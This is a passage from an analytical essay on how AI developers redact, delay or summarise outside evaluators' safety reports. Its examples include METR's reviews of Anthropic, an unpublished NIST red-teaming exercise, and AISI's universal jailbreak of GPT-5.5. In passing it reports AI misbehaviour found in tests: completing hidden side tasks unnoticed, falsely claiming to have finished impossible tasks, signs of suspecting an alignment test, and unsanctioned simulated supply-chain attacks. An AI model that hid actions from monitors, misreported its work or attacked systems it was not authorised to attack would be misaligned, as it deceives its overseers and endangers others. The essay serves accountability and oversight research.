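The first criterion lets the evaluator vouch for the rest of the document. In the pilot, Anthropic marked every cut where it occurred, and METR confirmed this. This gave readers some assurance that the unmarked pages matched what METR had read.

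In the pilot, a summary also partly replaced some redacted text. Anthropic had removed its explanation of how it had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between Opus 4 and an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR recommended summarizing it. According to the final version, Anthropic had given METR an estimate of the growth in "effective compute" behind Opus 4, along with some details of how Opus 4.1 differed. Effective compute measures how much computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without improving its algorithms. Readers still didn't get the estimate, but they learned what kind of evidence it was and that METR had seen it.

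METR agreed that the risk from internal use of Opus 4 was very low "based on the evidence and reasoning presented in the report", and extended that agreement to Opus 4.1 based on redacted information. Because METR stated the basis for each judgement, readers knew they could check the first against the published argument but had to take the second largely on trust.

The materiality criterion, as METR worded it, is too narrow because it covers only whether the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the company. Evidence that persuades an evaluator to agree can matter just as much, especially if the public argument is weak without it. METR went further than its wording in both reviews. In the pilot, it named the cuts that mattered to its assessment of Anthropic's claims, including claims it accepted, and in March it commented on the missing text's influence on its conclusions as a whole.

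The March cuts were also easier to tolerate because some of the most reassuring evidence was public. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Outsiders have no comparable record for a model that only its developer uses.

### Evidence that was never in the document

An audit of redactions covers only text that the company wrote and then removed. If the company leaves evidence out of the first draft, no black bar or footnote will alert the reader.

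During the Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of the answers changed METR's criticisms. For example, Anthropic had scanned the training environments (the tasks on which a model learns by trial and reward) for incentives to seek power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the environments and that a basic human check had found nothing to suggest these were more worrying than the others. Partly because of such answers, METR downgraded an issue from "significant" to "minor".

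Anthropic had published results from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that these experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide its actions, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

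METR published both points but did not review whether Anthropic should have put each piece of private correspondence in the report. The same limit applied to METR's updated review of the February 2026 risk report's section on automated research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in that document, but the argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey that readers could see only in summary. Counting redactions therefore does not show readers how much evidence is missing.

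Finding omissions means comparing the draft with what the company knows, which is far more work than comparing two versions of a text. Anthropic tried to automate this for its August 2026 risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code. It then told the model to look for places where the draft misrepresented what the company knew, left something out or redacted too much.

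The model finished in 24 minutes, and its review opened with a disclosure that a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's own report. That conflict of interest is serious because the report was about the danger of Anthropic's models, and a misaligned model would be a poor judge of it. The search is still a good idea, since no small team could read that much material. It would be more convincing if an outside evaluator chose the questions, ran the search and checked a sample of the results by hand.

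### The acceleration assessment of November 2026

METR's report of 5 November 2026 was a much harder test of redaction than the sabotage reviews. METR was trying to measure how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the subject where evidence of danger is hardest to separate from competitive advantage.

Anthropic gave METR extensive access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October, and they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees. METR's list of what Anthropic provided, given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), includes measurements from different stages of training, the computing power each stage used, test scores for unreleased models, the company's own analyses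 of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

Anthropic could still refuse individual requests. Brinsa notes that METR did not ask for or receive a chance to try the unreleased models itself. It therefore worked from the company's records and employees' explanations of those records.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were getting better at roughly double the pace of an earlier period, which ran from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago".

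The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR found that scores on this index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed.

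Readers can dispute this part of the report. For example, METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the figures for Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. Someone with better data on the earlier models could test the first explanation without seeing anything confidential.

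The causes are harder to check because outsiders cannot see some of the evidence METR used to choose between possible explanations. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as the explanation, but thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence, and someone who prepares experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

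The most serious loss for readers was the analysis of whether acceleration could continue. Mowshowitz says METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A government deciding how urgently to act would care more about that analysis than about whether last year's figure was 1.7 or 2.1. Without METR's reasons, it can't judge how long the conclusion is likely to hold.

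Anthropic gave one reason for all the cuts, saying they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The March sabotage report, by contrast, labelled each cut separately. METR partly made up for the lack of individual labels with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that the table or a description elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are, but they can't judge whether Anthropic's reason fits each one.

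Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, since METR found the redacted evidence more informative than what remained. But informative evidence can also complicate a conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. The range that METR would have found unsurprising, 1.3 to 3, is also slightly wider than the confidence interval from the public benchmark analysis. The redacted evidence may therefore not all point towards faster progress.

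### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Readers can rarely compare a public statement with the private version. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is an exception, because METR read the private version during the same investigation and published a companion review of the section on automated research.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic added, however, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using the private version's figures, METR found that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

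The public sentence said the factor was below two, which was true on Anthropic's best estimate of 1.97. At that speed, a year of research produces what used to take 23.6 months, compared with 24 months at exactly twice the old speed. The difference is about eleven days of work at the old pace, far too small for anyone to measure. But a reader told only that the factor was below two could reasonably have imagined 1.3 or 1.5, and at 1.5 a year of research produces only 18 months' worth.

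The public version also left out the company's doubt. "Not yet" implies that Anthropic knew it had not crossed the line, while in the private version it conceded that it might already have. That doubt mattered for judging how much warning the public could expect. A reader who had seen the private wording in August could have suspected then what METR concluded in November, that the July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

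Anthropic had a fair reason for its choice. It believed its estimate was probably too high, and newspapers might have reported "about two" as a doubling that had not happened. But it could have avoided this without showing competitors how to speed up their research, for instance by saying that its best estimate was slightly below two and that the true figure might be higher.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's review, but to its credit, it later allowed the private wording to be published. Publication also weakens any claim that the wording had to stay secret in August, unless the information lost its commercial value within three months. That is possible in a fast-moving industry, and would be a reason to release redacted passages after a fixed period.

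An ordinary audit of redactions could easily miss a precise statement that has been replaced with a vague one. Readers can see where a number has been blacked out, but a vague, complete sentence gives them no reason to look for a more precise one. To catch these changes, the evaluator has to check whether each cut has a good reason and also whether a reader of the public version would come away with the same belief as a reader of the private version.

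### Should the evidence be public?

Cotra favors publishing as much evidence as possible because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this risk are also mostly too imprecise for an evaluator to confirm or refute. She therefore thinks outsiders should spend less effort verifying those claims and more producing new evidence, as scientists do. Society will eventually need technical standards for managing the risk, and she doubts that anyone can write them while most of the relevant facts are known only to a few companies.

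Publication would help companies learn from each other and expose weak evaluators. It would also involve scientists who work for neither the companies nor the evaluators. These scientists would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but they stand to gain much less from faster development than company employees do. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would balance safety and speed differently.

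Developers reply that they cannot publish details for scientists without also revealing them to competitors. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged on X that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess" in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, a December 2026 letter to a British House of Commons committee.

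Cotra accepts some redactions for intellectual property, so she and the developers mostly disagree about which facts deserve protection. Her argument is stronger for some facts than for others, because the public gains when companies copy each other's methods of monitoring AI agents but may lose when they copy a way to make AI research twice as fast.

This distinction supports redacting instructions for faster research, but not everything connected with acceleration. An evaluator could publish how large the effect is, how it varies between kinds of work, and what might slow it down, while leaving out the methods. Even a size estimate could encourage rivals to invest, as McCandlish's argument implies, but Anthropic had already allowed METR to publish the headline figure of about two, so rivals knew the effect was large. Withholding each further detail needs its own justification, and outsiders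 cannot tell from a single general reason whether each redaction had one.

Companies can also share evidence with people who are neither competitors nor the general public. On 27 November, the Commons committee had asked Anthropic for the full report or, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), an explanation of each cut. White declined to provide the missing information. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied that a good case for withholding material from publication "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He is right that the argument about rivals doesn't by itself justify withholding material from a committee that isn't a rival. The company can still worry about leaks, but that is a separate objection whose strength depends on the committee's security arrangements.

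Confidential disclosure would provide a second check on METR's judgement without giving the evidence to every developer. It would not meet Cotra's standard, because scientists elsewhere still could not examine the data, and politicians may lack the expertise to examine it for them. A small panel of independent scientists, bound by the same confidentiality rules as METR, would come closer. If the panel read the unredacted evidence and made its own estimate before seeing METR's, agreement between the two estimates would be stronger evidence than another endorsement of METR's text.

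### What a redaction statement can prove

A redaction statement is the evaluator's account of material that readers cannot see. Three of METR's statements from 2026 show how much the wording matters. METR said in its May Frontier Risk Report that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information from the four companies was important to its conclusions. It said in the companion review in November that the text described every redaction important to its conclusions. It said in the acceleration assessment published the same day that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

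A reader who trusts METR can treat the May report as nearly complete. The companion review has gaps, but the reader knows what kind of evidence is missing. For the acceleration assessment, the reader has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", in METR's words, quoted by Brinsa.

All three statements show that an outsider saw the missing material and could say whether it mattered. So a company can't remove the substance of a report and present the rest as complete unless the evaluator goes along with it.

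But the evaluator's statement cannot show that a cut was necessary. When METR reports that Anthropic removed information to avoid helping other developers, it is recording the company's reason. In the sabotage reviews, METR went further by comparing the reasons with the passages and giving its own verdict. Readers should check whether they are reading the company's reason or the evaluator's verdict, since a company's explanation can look like an endorsement when it appears in the evaluator's report.

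The statement also doesn't necessarily reveal which way the missing evidence points. Suppose a reader who has seen only the public evidence gives even odds that AI has doubled a company's research speed. An evaluator who has seen everything puts the probability at 80%, or odds of four to one. If the evaluator would also have given even odds on the public evidence alone, they must have judged that the hidden evidence favours a doubling by four to one. But the reader can't tell whether that judgement comes from one excellent measurement, several poor measurements with the same flaw, or a mistake.

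Even this inference requires the evaluator to give two estimates, one based on the public evidence and one based on all the evidence. METR came close to providing both in the 2025 pilot, when it separated its conclusion about Opus 4 from its conclusion about Opus 4.1. It came close again in its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February report, where it judged the original evidence separately from what came later. An evaluator can usually give the first estimate without revealing secrets, because that estimate relies only on public evidence.

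Readers can infer much less when the company can also redact the description of what it removed. From "We cannot show the results of an internal test of research speed," a reader learns what is missing and who might be able to supply it. "We cannot describe some of the evidence" could refer to a minor technical detail or to the main reason for the conclusion. METR faced this problem with some of Anthropic's November redactions. Its table limited the problem, but readers still cannot independently check whether a vague entry needs to be that vague.

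## Reports that are withheld, delayed or released only as summaries

A commissioner can keep a report's findings from the people who need them without cutting anything from the report. It can withhold the finished report from the public, or publish it only after making the decision it could have changed, such as whether to release a model. It can also publish its own summary in place of the report, which leaves readers without the evaluator's version to compare it with.

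Suppose an evaluator finds that a model's safeguards fail in a third of its tests. If the report stays unpublished, customers don't learn about the failures. If it appears a month after the launch, attackers have had a month to exploit the failures before customers learn about them. If the company releases only a summary saying that the safeguards "held in most tests", the statement is true but makes the model sound safer than it is. Each of these can also happen for ordinary reasons, such as slow work or legal advice.

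### The NIST exercise of October 2024

The clearest known case of non-publication involves a government agency. In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and voluntary guidance, piloted a testing programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a public red-teaming round. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). Participants tried to make chatbots give harmful food advice, invent travel information and reveal the plots of films and television series.

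The organisers chose the red-teamers for a second exercise from the 30 highest scorers. The exercise ran alongside CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security held in Arlington, Virginia, on 24–26 October. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on an August 2025 WIRED investigation, reports that about 40 AI researchers took part over two days. That figure may include people other than the selected red-teamers.

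Four companies had applied to have their systems attacked, and some of their staff attended. The targets were Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's generator of video avatars, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. The participants also had to judge whether one of NIST's own documents worked as a guide for testers. The document, AI 600-1, lists the risks of generative AI and suggests ways to reduce them.

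The participants found 139 ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when they asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. They got other systems to disclose personal data or give guidance for cyberattacks. They also reportedly found some of the categories in NIST's AI 600-1 too vague to use in practice, so the report was unfavorable to NIST as well as to the companies.

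NIST did not publish the report. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that the findings were kept private to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. By their account, officials were guessing how their new superiors would react, not following an order. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to past suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

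Participants have offered their own explanations. One, speaking anonymously, suspected political hostility to work on diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government's interest had shifted from everyday harms to mainly weapons of mass destruction. *unofficial publication* (2025), a blog post by a participant, says that the report "was never published" and that this was January 2025, and invites readers to draw their own conclusions. Participants are more reliable on what they wrote than on why NIST withheld it, because they did not make that decision.

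The administration's later policy gives the first theory some support. In its AI action plan of July 2025, the administration called for this kind of red-teaming, so it evidently had no general objection to attacking AI systems. But in the same plan it told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "diversity, equity, and inclusion" from its risk framework. A report organised around NIST's existing categories would have been full of terms the administration wanted to delete. It would also have been useful to anyone revising the framework, since it recorded where testers had found the categories unworkable.

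NIST, by comparison, published the results of its ARIA pilot, including the red-teaming, on 13 November 2025, about thirteen months after the testing, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). NIST (2025) listed risk scores for three unnamed applications and the results of checks on whether they had broken their rules. In the calibrated set of those checks, the answer was yes 49 times and no 218 times.

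The two exercises had the same agency and organiser, took place in the same season, and used some of the same testers. NIST was willing to publish the pilot, so it wasn't refusing to release all red-teaming results. Slow work doesn't explain the difference well, because the conference participants had already written their report. But the pilot was much less sensitive. Its testers tried to extract television spoilers, which stood in for private or dangerous information, while the conference testers produced real attacks on commercial products.

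Security would have been a good reason to withhold the 139 methods, but not to withhold their number, the kinds of failure or the comments on AI 600-1, none of which help an attacker. The companies may also have agreed to take part only if their results stayed confidential, in which case NIST could say so. The security explanation would be easy to believe if NIST had released a version without the attack instructions and company names. It is harder to find an innocent explanation for NIST's silence about the criticism of its own guidance.

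The companies could still learn about their models' weaknesses because their representatives were present. Others lost more, since a business choosing an AI system couldn't see the failures, and other developers couldn't check whether their models had the same weakness in Marathi or Telugu. A year later, Kennedy and colleagues presented a paper on the exercise at a workshop of the same conference. It described the design but gave no figures for the results, and referred to the agency behind the exercise as "an undisclosed U.S. government partner".

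### Government tests that the public cannot see

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of advanced models that developers had not released, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the center models with reduced or no safeguards, and its agreements with them allow testing in classified settings.

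In June the Trump administration reportedly told the center to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, citing The Wall Street Journal). Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and they had not resumed by 8 November. That day, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). By then the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

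National security is a plausible reason for some of this secrecy. A hostile government could use a precise account of how well a model finds software flaws to decide which model to steal. The center also has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and no permanent director. This weak capacity could explain why it publishes little, but not an instruction to stop.

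The reported halt applied to the center's reports on leading models in general, favorable or not, so it is poor evidence that officials disliked any particular finding. Its larger effect is that outsiders can no longer notice if reports are suppressed selectively. While the center was publishing, a missing report on a major model would have stood out. The center could restore part of that check by listing the models it has tested and the test dates, without any results, but NIST gave only the total.

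Critics told the Associated Press that the center might alter or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that working more closely with the White House could bring it prominence and money. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more funding and support. This suggests that at least one of the companies it tests was not trying to get rid of it, though a company could support the center and still prefer that its results stay private.

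The government has also withheld its rules for testing AI models. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the framework requires secrecy, permits publication or leaves the choice to officials.

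The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still publishes findings that are unwelcome to developers. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Three days earlier, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that OpenAI and Anthropic would not let AISI test their new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

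The reports of withheld access came before that finding was public, which is a reason for caution. The companies may also have had security concerns. AISI has published an incident report about unsanctioned behaviour by an agent during one of its cyber tests, and on 1 October it described recent changes to the security of its evaluations and the work that remained. If security was the obstacle, access should return once AISI completes that work. If the companies give new models to government testers that don't publish but not to AISI, the one that does, publication will look like the more likely reason.

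### Reports that arrive after the decision

In April 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5 before its release and found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats a model's safeguards across many requests. The technique took six hours of expert work to develop and succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI could not check the final version because the copy it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI disclosed all of this in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April.

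In this case, unlike in the NIST exercise, the adverse finding reached the public. But no one received AISI's verdict on the fix before the launch. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no company should make that decision.

The safeguards mattered so much because OpenAI gave everyone access to GPT-5.5, whereas Anthropic had kept its similarly capable Claude Mythos Preview from the general public. OpenAI relied on the safeguards to block dangerous cyber requests from people it had not vetted, so a universal jailbreak would give those people abilities the company meant to reserve for approved security professionals.

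OpenAI had some evidence that its repair worked. It hired outside red-teamers for separate campaigns and reported that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak "from these campaigns". Read literally, that does not include the jailbreak AISI found. Transformer acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts. But a retest by the people who broke the first version would have been much better evidence.

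A configuration error is a believable accident in the rush before a launch, but it would have been easy to correct if OpenAI had been willing to wait. The institute had needed six hours to break the earlier safeguards, so a useful retest might have taken only days. A prompt, published retest after the launch would support the view that the error was an accident, while repeated technical problems at the same stage of later tests would count against it.

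METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026 came even later. Anthropic published its reports in February and August, so the gaps below are ranges that allow for any date in those months.

| Anthropic's risk report | Section reviewed | METR's review | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Automated research | May 2026 | 2 to 4 months |
| August 2026 | Misalignment | 20 October 2026 | 7 to 11 weeks |
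| August 2026 | Automated research | 5 November 2026 | 9 to 14 weeks |

The August report covered models that Anthropic already had in July, and by September METR was assessing a newer one, Claude Mythos 5.1. Both autumn reviews therefore came too late to affect how Anthropic used the July models in the first months, but they could still affect how it wrote the next report and used later models.

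Most of the last gap seems to have been time METR spent on the investigation. METR finished the investigation behind the 5 November publications only a week before they appeared, so Anthropic's review can have added no more than about a week after that, although discussions about redactions may have slowed METR earlier. Anthropic's comments also improved some of the methodology of the 20 October review, so it would be misleading to count the time spent on them as obstruction.

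A delay can also help a company that didn't cause it. Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, but by May METR had newer evidence for that conclusion. A reader who saw only the final verdict might think METR had accepted the original argument, so it helped that METR published both versions of its review.

Some evidence about a model becomes available only after its release. Claude Opus 4.6's uneventful first weeks in public use reassured METR, but no reviewer could have had that evidence before the release decision. Companies that want outside advice on a release therefore have to ask for a judgement based on weaker evidence, and a more confident verdict from a month later is not a substitute for it.

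Readers need four dates to tell whether the evaluator worked slowly or the company delayed the report: when the evaluator received the material, when it sent the company a draft, when the company answered, and when the report came out. Three small corrections do not explain why a company held a draft for two months, but the company has not delayed anything if the evaluator spent those months interviewing staff. Publishing the dates would reveal no secrets. Some of OpenAI's agreements give it the right to request delays, and the dates would also show how often it uses that right.

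### When the commissioner writes the summary

OpenAI published its own summary of WilmerHale's investigation into Sam Altman's dismissal and kept the rest private. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold a full report. Employees speak more freely to a lawyer who will not publish what they say, and publishing a privileged report can expose it to use in lawsuits. But a company can protect testimony and legal advice while still letting someone else describe the conclusions.

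A fair summary of such an investigation would list the questions the firm had to answer, give its answers, and identify any questions it could not settle. The firm could then confirm in a sentence that the summary was accurate and left out no major conclusion. Without that, a reader can't tell whether the investigation cleared a chief executive on every point or only on those the client chose to mention.

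System cards raise the same difficulty repeatedly, because developers use each one to report the work of several evaluators. GPT-5.5 is an unusually good case for checking how faithful such summaries are, because AISI published its own account on 30 April, a week after OpenAI's (Willison, 2026). The table compares OpenAI's version with AISI's findings as reported in two press articles, The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* and *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*.

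| Finding | OpenAI's system card | AISI's account, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 1 attempt in 10 | 2 attempts in 10 |
| Expert-level cyber tasks | 66.7% solved at the first attempt, give or take 15.9 points | 71.4% solved |
| Best result by any model on the network attack | 3 in 10, model not named | 3 in 10, by Claude Mythos Preview |
| Simulated attack on an industrial control system | Not solved | Not solved; the model got stuck on ordinary IT steps before the control system |
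| Safeguards | Universal jailbreak found; final version not verified | Universal jailbreak found; final version not verified |

The differences between OpenAI's and AISI's figures are small. One extra success in ten attempts could easily be luck, and 71.4% is well inside the margin OpenAI gave. AISI may have run more attempts after OpenAI finished its card, or tested a slightly different version. Both of OpenAI's figures make the model look less dangerous than AISI's do, but also less capable, so they don't obviously make the product look better.

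OpenAI told its readers that another model had done better on the network attack, but not that Anthropic had judged that model too dangerous for general release. The omission matters because the comparison between the two models was central to the argument over whether OpenAI should have released GPT-5.5 to everyone.

OpenAI's account of the industrial test was true but short enough to mislead. A reader could reasonably conclude from it that GPT-5.5 was not good enough to attack industrial equipment. According to The Decoder, AISI found that the model had failed earlier, in the ordinary computer network that an attacker must cross before reaching the control system, so the test revealed little about what the model could do to that system. OpenAI may simply have cut this detail to save space. It kept the most embarrassing finding, the universal jailbreak, which a company intent on hiding bad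 news would have cut first.

When an evaluator's own report is not available, readers have to look for its findings in the developer's system card. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for deception, and OpenAI summarised the result as low rates of covert action, "with one exception". The exception was an impossible programming task, which the model falsely claimed to have completed in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. This result appears under a heading about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), so a reader who wanted to know whether the model lies about its work might not look there.

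OpenAI also kept a caveat about a good result. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that didn't sandbag on any of Apollo's tasks of a certain type. But in one related test, 52% of the samples in which the model had a reason to underperform contained clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment, and some named the kind of test. A model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. A summary that includes such a caveat deserves more trust than one that reports only the good result, although the emphasis could still be OpenAI's rather than Apollo's.

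A developer's summary sometimes doesn't make clear whose findings it reports. OpenAI's account of tests by SecureBio refers to SecureBio by name until near the end, where a favourable sentence begins "Overall, we found". That sentence reports that the models regularly steered risky questions towards safer answers. The "we" is probably left over from SecureBio's draft, which would make the finding SecureBio's, but a reader could take it for OpenAI's. The same passage includes SecureBio's less favourable conclusion that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained "a critical biosecurity consideration".

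A developer could easily solve this problem by quoting the evaluator's conclusion and putting its own response underneath. METR's sign-off on its Claude Mythos 5.1 summary gave similar protection.

Readers are worst off when a company describes the work of an evaluator that does not publish. OpenAI's card has two short passages on the US center's tests of GPT-5.5, and neither contains a score. The same card gives success rates and relative costs for tests by Irregular, a commercial security company, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission. The center found no "broad increase" in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. There could still have been a narrow increase. Readers also aren't told how dangerous the older model was, and OpenAI had already placed GPT-5.5's immediate predecessor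 in its High category for biological risk.

The center may have asked OpenAI to be vague. Its testers worked with other parts of the government on scenarios involving national security, and exact results could be classified. If so, OpenAI published as much as it was allowed to. But a company that wanted to obscure an unwelcome result would write much the same two passages, and since June there has been little prospect of a public report from the center that readers could compare them with. The center could confirm in one sentence that OpenAI's description was fair without revealing anything secret.

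## Pressure on evaluators before and after they report

Evaluators usually want the company to invite them back, and the employees who talk to them want to keep their jobs. The company can therefore influence both groups without editing the report. If the evaluator has already softened the report, the company doesn't need to cut or delay it.

Open retaliation means punishing someone for a finding or for passing it on, for example by withdrawing a tester's access or dismissing an employee. Self-restraint means an evaluator chooses to leave something out because of how the company might react. Outsiders can investigate retaliation because it usually happens at an identifiable time and has a victim who may complain. Self-restraint leaves no trace unless the evaluator admits to it, and it can occur even if the company has never threatened anyone.

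### Influence without censorship

Choosing evaluators carelessly can reassure a company as much as choosing ones it expects to be friendly, because evaluators who lack the skill to find problems may also write a mild report. Nathan Labenz thought that most of GPT-4's outside testers had little or no skill at writing prompts. He says they repeatedly underestimated the model because their prompts kept it from reasoning step by step. He doesn't suggest that OpenAI chose them for their lack of skill.

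The company also decides how much time an evaluator gets. For its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days, ran only a small number of its own tests, and called the result preliminary. Jurkovic and colleagues likewise described their October review of Anthropic's risk report as "relatively lightweight". Short assignments put pressure on evaluators if the company gives more time to those whose last report it liked, but an assignment may also be short because both sides are busy.

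Confidentiality agreements can keep evaluators quiet after a report is out. An evaluator who thinks the company is misdescribing the findings may be unable to correct the company without revealing something confidential. Vague terms make this worse, because the evaluator has to guess what the company would tolerate, and a cautious evaluator will assume it would tolerate little.

The hope of repeat access can lead even an evaluator that cares only about safety to omit criticism. Suppose an evaluator expects to assess the same company ten more times and thinks that including one minor criticism would raise the chance of losing access by five percentage points. Including it would then mean half an assessment fewer on average. If half an assessment would do more for safety than the criticism, the evaluator has a good reason to leave it out. But the same reasoning will apply to the next report,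 so readers will get a series of reports that each omit something.

Evaluators also know that developers can usually choose whether to invite them back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, provides for outside evaluations. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework to comply with Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that this one is weaker, because it says only that the company "may solicit and obtain input".

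### What METR left out of its Frontier Risk Report

Evaluators rarely admit to holding back, but METR did in its May 2026 report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to keep good relationships with the companies, and this influenced both the terms it offered and its decisions during the pilot. It set "a relatively high bar" for contesting the companies' redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment", and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety.

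The companies' redactions removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims. METR did not flag these cuts individually because it flagged only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it called subjective. It stood by its claims and conclusions despite the redactions, and said future assessments should have clearer standards for what the public gets to see.

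METR's explanation for the missing claims is reasonable but incomplete. METR says it dropped only claims that were both weakly supported and marginal, and a careful editor would cut many such claims anyway. But its statement doesn't show whether it treated flattering claims the same way. If it dropped weak, marginal criticism but kept equally weak, marginal praise, the report would favour the companies even if every sentence in it were true. METR could have had a colleague with no contact with the companies make these decisions, or published the number of claims it dropped.

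Readers probably lost more from the decision to avoid comparisons. A government or business customer would want to know which of the four companies had the weakest safeguards, and the company in last place would have had a strong reason to improve. But METR might not have persuaded four competitors to join an exercise that ranked them, particularly as each could leave without the public knowing. METR seems to have given up some of the report's usefulness to have a report at all. That was sensible for a pilot but would be harder to defend as a permanent policy.

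A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in May, but it became less true in September, when the heads of several companies publicly promised to give evaluators access. A company that made this promise would have to explain why its evaluator had quit, so evaluators can now risk arguing about more redactions than METR did.

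METR deserves credit for disclosing the omissions, since no outsider could have discovered them. Readers can now expect the report to be somewhat more favorable to the companies than METR's private opinion, though they can't know how much more favorable, or to which company.

### The tester who went to OpenAI's board

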